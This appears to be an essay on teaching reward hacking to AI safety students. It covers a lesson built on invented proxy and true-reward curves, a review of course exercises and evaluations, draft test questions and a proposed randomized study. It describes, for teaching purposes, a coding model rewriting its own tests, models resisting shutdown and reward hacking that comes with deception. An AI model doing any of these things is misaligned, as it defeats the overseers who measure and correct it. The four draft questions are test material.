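The lesson takes about 50 minutes. It starts with a graph of a proxy score that rises from 20 to 80 over 100 training steps. Before any discussion, students write down where they would stop training and why. They can't tell from the graph where to stop, and a few will probably say so, but choosing a number gives everyone a reason to care about the next graph.

The teacher then adds four curves for the true reward, using invented numbers. All four are compatible with the same proxy line.

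| Step | Proxy | Steady rise | Hump | Collapse | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 28 | 14 |
| 40 | 53 | 35 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| 60 | 65 | 41 | 38 | 44 | 22 |
| 80 | 74 | 46 | 29 | 5 | 38 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 50 |

Each curve comes with a cause. The steady rise could come from a proxy whose errors are random and don't favor bad answers. The hump could come from a proxy that rewards length even though longer answers help only up to a point. In the collapse, a coding model starts rewriting its tests after step 60. In the dip, the proxy overrates a common kind of bad answer but gives the best answers even higher scores.

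Students may doubt that a dip can happen, so the teacher can work through a small example with best-of-n sampling. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are plain and worth 0.5, 35% are flattering and worth nothing, and 5% are excellent and worth 1. The proxy ranks flattering answers above plain ones and excellent answers above both. Average quality is 0.35 with one sample. It falls to 0.25 with four samples, because a flattering answer usually ranks highest. It rises to 0.56 with 16, because the samples probably include an excellent answer.

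Students now work out how well their stopping choice would have done. The next table gives the true reward that four strategies would earn on each curve.

| Strategy | Steady rise | Hump | Collapse | Dip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 40, where the hump peaks | 35 | 40 | 36 | 12 | 30.8 |
| Stop at step 60 | 41 | 38 | 44 | 22 | 36.3 |
| Measure quality every 20 steps, stop at the first fall, keep the best version | 50 | 40 | 44 | 20 | 38.5 |
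| Measure every 20 steps to the end, keep the best version | 50 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 46.0 |

Someone who knows only the hump-shaped curve, including exactly where it peaks, does perfectly on that curve but worst overall. If the four curves are equally likely, step 60 is the best choice for a developer who can't measure quality. A developer who measures quality throughout does about 10 points better. In practice the measurements would cost money and contain errors, so the advantage would be smaller.

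In the third step, the teacher shows only the average of several runs and asks students to sketch one of the runs. The ten invented runs from the discussion of coding tasks would work, since no single run follows their smooth average. At step 50, for example, six runs solve 25% of problems honestly and four solve none.

Students see the original plot from Gao and colleagues last, with its setup. Lambert has a suitable slide, which shows the proxy score as a dashed line and the gold score as a solid one. Students write a caption that names the six-billion-parameter gold model, the range of proxy sizes, the optimization method and the measure on the horizontal axis. They then decide which of the four invented curves the plot resembles and what would have to stay the same for another system to produce a similar curve. Showing this plot last should make it harder to treat the other shapes as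 rare exceptions, though the best order is a guess.

A real decision is a good way to end this step. Lambert notes that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a version with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning rather than the versions that did best on chat benchmarks graded by a language model. Their several imperfect measures disagreed, so there was no single peak to find.

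In the last few minutes, the teacher asks what none of the graphs could show and describes the evidence that hacking in one task can come with deception in others.

### Hands-on exercises in existing courses

Some courses already let students cause reward hacking themselves. One is ARENA, an in-person program in London that teaches technical AI safety skills over about five weeks. *PPO and RLHF*, from the online study guide arena-in-12-weeks, describes ARENA's RLHF exercise, which rewards a model for the number of periods in its text. Without a KL penalty, the model starts producing abbreviations such as "U.S.", version numbers and choppy fragments, until the text stops reading like language. The guide tells learners to look at the text alongside the score. Learners can also choose to run the exercise with and without the penalty, using the same starting model, prompts and random seed.

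Having learners read the bad text themselves teaches the basic idea of reward hacking better than any graph. But the exercise makes the true reward unusually easy to judge. Learners can reject a page of stray periods at a glance, while a flattering answer or a subtly altered test can look fine. One pair of runs also can't show how much results vary from run to run.

The exercise would fit the lesson better if learners hid the text, chose a stopping step from the reward alone, and then rated samples of text from several points in the run. Repeating the run with five seeds would show how much the results vary, but it would take more computing time. That is already a constraint, since arena-in-12-weeks recommends even the single comparison only if time permits.

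Exercises that ARENA added in 2026 relate to the fifth goal. In one set, learners work with small models that became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. These models didn't learn by exploiting a reward, so a teacher would have to explain the connection to reward hacking. Learners also diagnose a failed experiment in this set, which is good practice for reading plots skeptically. In another set, learners test whether models that resist being shut down have a more innocent reason for doing so, such as confusion. The same check is needed when a model appears to reward hack at a high rate.

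University courses put more emphasis on building the methods. An assignment in Stanford's *CS 234* has students design a reward, then implement RLHF and DPO for a simulated robot. Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines* introduce a KL constraint "to prevent exploitation in the reward model". This constraint can't rule out exploits close to the starting model, so a project using it could ask students to look for such an exploit. *SafeRLHub*, a website for newcomers, has interactive demonstrations of agents that exploit badly designed rewards, with examples from published research.

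### What course evaluations measure

Several course organizers have published evaluations, but these mostly measure participants' confidence and satisfaction. The 26 people who completed ARENA in June 2026 rated their ability to implement RLHF at 4.6 out of 10 beforehand and 8.5 afterward, and their understanding of basic reinforcement learning concepts at 4.0 and 8.1. Some also asked for more guidance on telling strong evaluations from weak ones, including on baselines and statistical significance, topics close to the first and third learning goals.

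In its report on the previous program, ARENA concedes that self-assessment is an imperfect way to measure skill. After both programs, it asked participants how accurate their initial ratings had been. In the earlier group, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their skills. This is a sensible check on the initial ratings, but it can't reveal a mistake that participants still hold at the end. For example, someone who finished the program convinced that every run has one peak could still confidently rate their skill a 9.

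BlueDot Impact came closer to measuring understanding in its June 2024 alignment course. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, describes self-graded comprehension exercises and interviews in which most participants could recall the gist of the main techniques. However, a student who correctly remembers from the single-curve diagram that quality rises and then falls may still expect that pattern everywhere. Attendance had also dropped to 67% by the eighth session, so people who struggled may be missing from the later evidence. Some participants asked for more diagrams, which makes it more important to choose good ones.

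Harvard (2025) surveyed students in a course on AI alignment and safety taught by Boaz Barak. The 35 overall ratings averaged 4.43 out of 5, but ratings of the feedback on students' work averaged 3.59. One student complained that the course took current industry research "as gospel" and wanted more debate. A satisfaction survey can't show whether the other students accepted too much of that research uncritically.

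Courses outside alignment rely on similar evidence. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports how well 26 students believed they had mastered six skills. All agreed that they had learned to use AI to support their own thinking, while 73% agreed the course was valuable overall.

### Four test questions

A better model is the concept inventory used by physics teachers, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers match common misconceptions. The best known, the Force Concept Inventory, asks about familiar kinds of motion and requires no calculation. Test developers usually collect wrong answers from students' own explanations, then interview students to check that they choose each answer for the expected reason. The wrong answers below come from the six beliefs instead, so they are a first draft that would need the same interviews. The belief behind each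 answer is in parentheses.

Question 1. A team is training a chatbot against a fixed reward model. The score has risen at every check, and the team has no other measure of quality. What can the team conclude about the chatbot's quality so far?

- It has improved since the start. (Early optimization always helps.)
- It rose at first and must now be near its peak or past it. (Every run follows the same curve.)
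- It can't have fallen far yet. (Decline is gradual.)
- The score doesn't settle whether quality rose or fell. (Correct.)

Question 2. Averaged over 20 training runs, the share of problems solved honestly falls slowly between steps 100 and 200. What happened in the individual runs?

- Each one fell slowly. (Decline is gradual, and every run follows the same curve.)
- Each one collapsed suddenly, at a different step. (An overcorrection.)
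- The average fits both of these, so the team has to look at the runs. (Correct.)

Question 3. With best-of-n sampling, quality was highest at 16 samples and lower at 32 and 64. What follows?

- Quality will be lower still at 1,000 samples. (There is exactly one turning point.)
- Reinforcement learning against the same reward model should stop at 1.8 nats, the KL divergence for 16 samples. (The horizontal axis is one dial.)
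- The result is no help in choosing a number of samples. (An overcorrection.)
- Sixteen is the best number tested, and other numbers and methods need their own measurements. (Correct.)

Question 4. A coding model learned to rewrite its tests during training. The developers blocked the model's access to the tests, and its results on coding problems recovered. What should they check next?

- Nothing, because quality has recovered. (The only harm is lower quality on the same task.)
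- Whether training stopped before the peak. (Stopping in time is safe.)
- Whether the model misbehaves on other tasks or has found another exploit. (Correct.)

Teachers should look at which wrong answers students choose before and after the lesson, because a total score would leave out much of the information in their answers. They should also ask for a sentence of explanation with each answer, since some students will guess.

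### A randomized study

People who answer such questions correctly may still make bad decisions, so a randomized study should also test when participants choose to stop training a model. Everyone would read the same short explanation of proxy and true reward, including a warning that quality doesn't always peak and fall. Half would then study the single-curve diagram, and half would study the set of four curves for the same amount of time. Because both groups get the warning, any difference between them should come from the diagrams.

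Participants would next manage 12 unfamiliar training runs. They would see the proxy score 20 steps at a time, and each time could stop, continue, or request a measurement of true quality. They would earn the true reward of the version they submit, minus a deduction for any measurements. The main outcome would be how far they fall short of the best version available. On the four invented curves, someone who always stopped at step 40 would fall short by about 15 points on average, and someone who always stopped at step 60 by about 10.

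The choice of runs could decide the result. The single-curve group might well do better if every run had a hump, and would probably do worse if most runs collapsed. The researchers should therefore report results for each shape separately and commit to their analysis in advance. They should also take some runs from published experiments, so that the group with four curves can't do well just by recognizing examples from the lesson.

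*Enhancing Conceptual Knowledge of Energy in Biology with Incorrect Representations* offers some practical guidance on comparing diagrams. Its researchers calculated that they needed 252 students to detect a medium-sized difference among three groups. They spread the three diagrams almost equally across each class so that differences between classes wouldn't distort the comparison. With only two groups, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 100 people in each. ARENA takes fewer than 30 people at a time, so it would need seven or eight programs to reach that total. A large online course could finish much sooner.

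The energy researchers also had trouble with their 18-question test, which scored 0.57 before the lesson and 0.71 after, on a scale where 1 means that all the questions measure the same thing consistently. A four-question test would probably score lower, so a study of reward hacking should use several questions for each belief. The energy researchers also regretted not including a group that saw no diagram. Adding a text-only group to the reward hacking study would take another 100 people, but it would show whether either diagram is better than none.

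A second round of stopping decisions a few weeks later would show whether any benefit lasts. If the group with four curves did no better on collapses and dips, or was worse at explaining what a proxy is, teachers would have good reason to keep the single curve and improve its caption.

### Limited time and the need for a simple idea

Many courses don't have time for the full 50-minute lesson. It would take longer than all the core readings in BlueDot Impact's unit on training safer models. MAIA sets no work outside its weekly meetings, so the lesson would take up much of a meeting's discussion time. Even at ARENA, a full-time program, about ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, most often because the lectures felt rushed.

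A 15-minute version could keep the stopping choice and show the hump and the collapse side by side, each with its cause in the caption. It would leave out the dip, the individual runs and the original plot. That is a loss, especially for the third goal, but students would still learn that they can't tell from a rising score when to stop.

Beginners may also need one clear idea before they can use four curves. The lesson tries to provide it at the start, when students find that they can't infer quality from the proxy. Research on learning from errors has had mixed results on how much beginners can handle. *Enhancing Conceptual Knowledge of Energy in Biology with Incorrect Representations* describes, in its background section, two mathematics studies in which students who knew less learned more from correct examples while advanced students benefited from incorrect ones, and a third study that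 found no such difference. These findings apply only loosely here, because none of the four curves is an error. A teacher whose class is struggling with what a proxy is should probably stay with two curves.

The more serious risk is that students who see four curves will conclude that the outcome can't be predicted. The course should explain that how likely each shape is depends on the setting. In ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model, a hump is a reasonable first guess. Suppose 90% of runs have the hump from the lesson and the other three shapes split the remaining 10% equally. Stopping at step 40 then earns 38.8 points on average, compared with 37.8 at step 60, which reverses the earlier answer. For a coding agent that can access its own tests, a sudden jump is more plausible.

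The overcorrected answers in the second and third test questions would help a teacher notice this problem. If many students choose them after the lesson, the next class should see fewer curves and spend longer on what causes each one.
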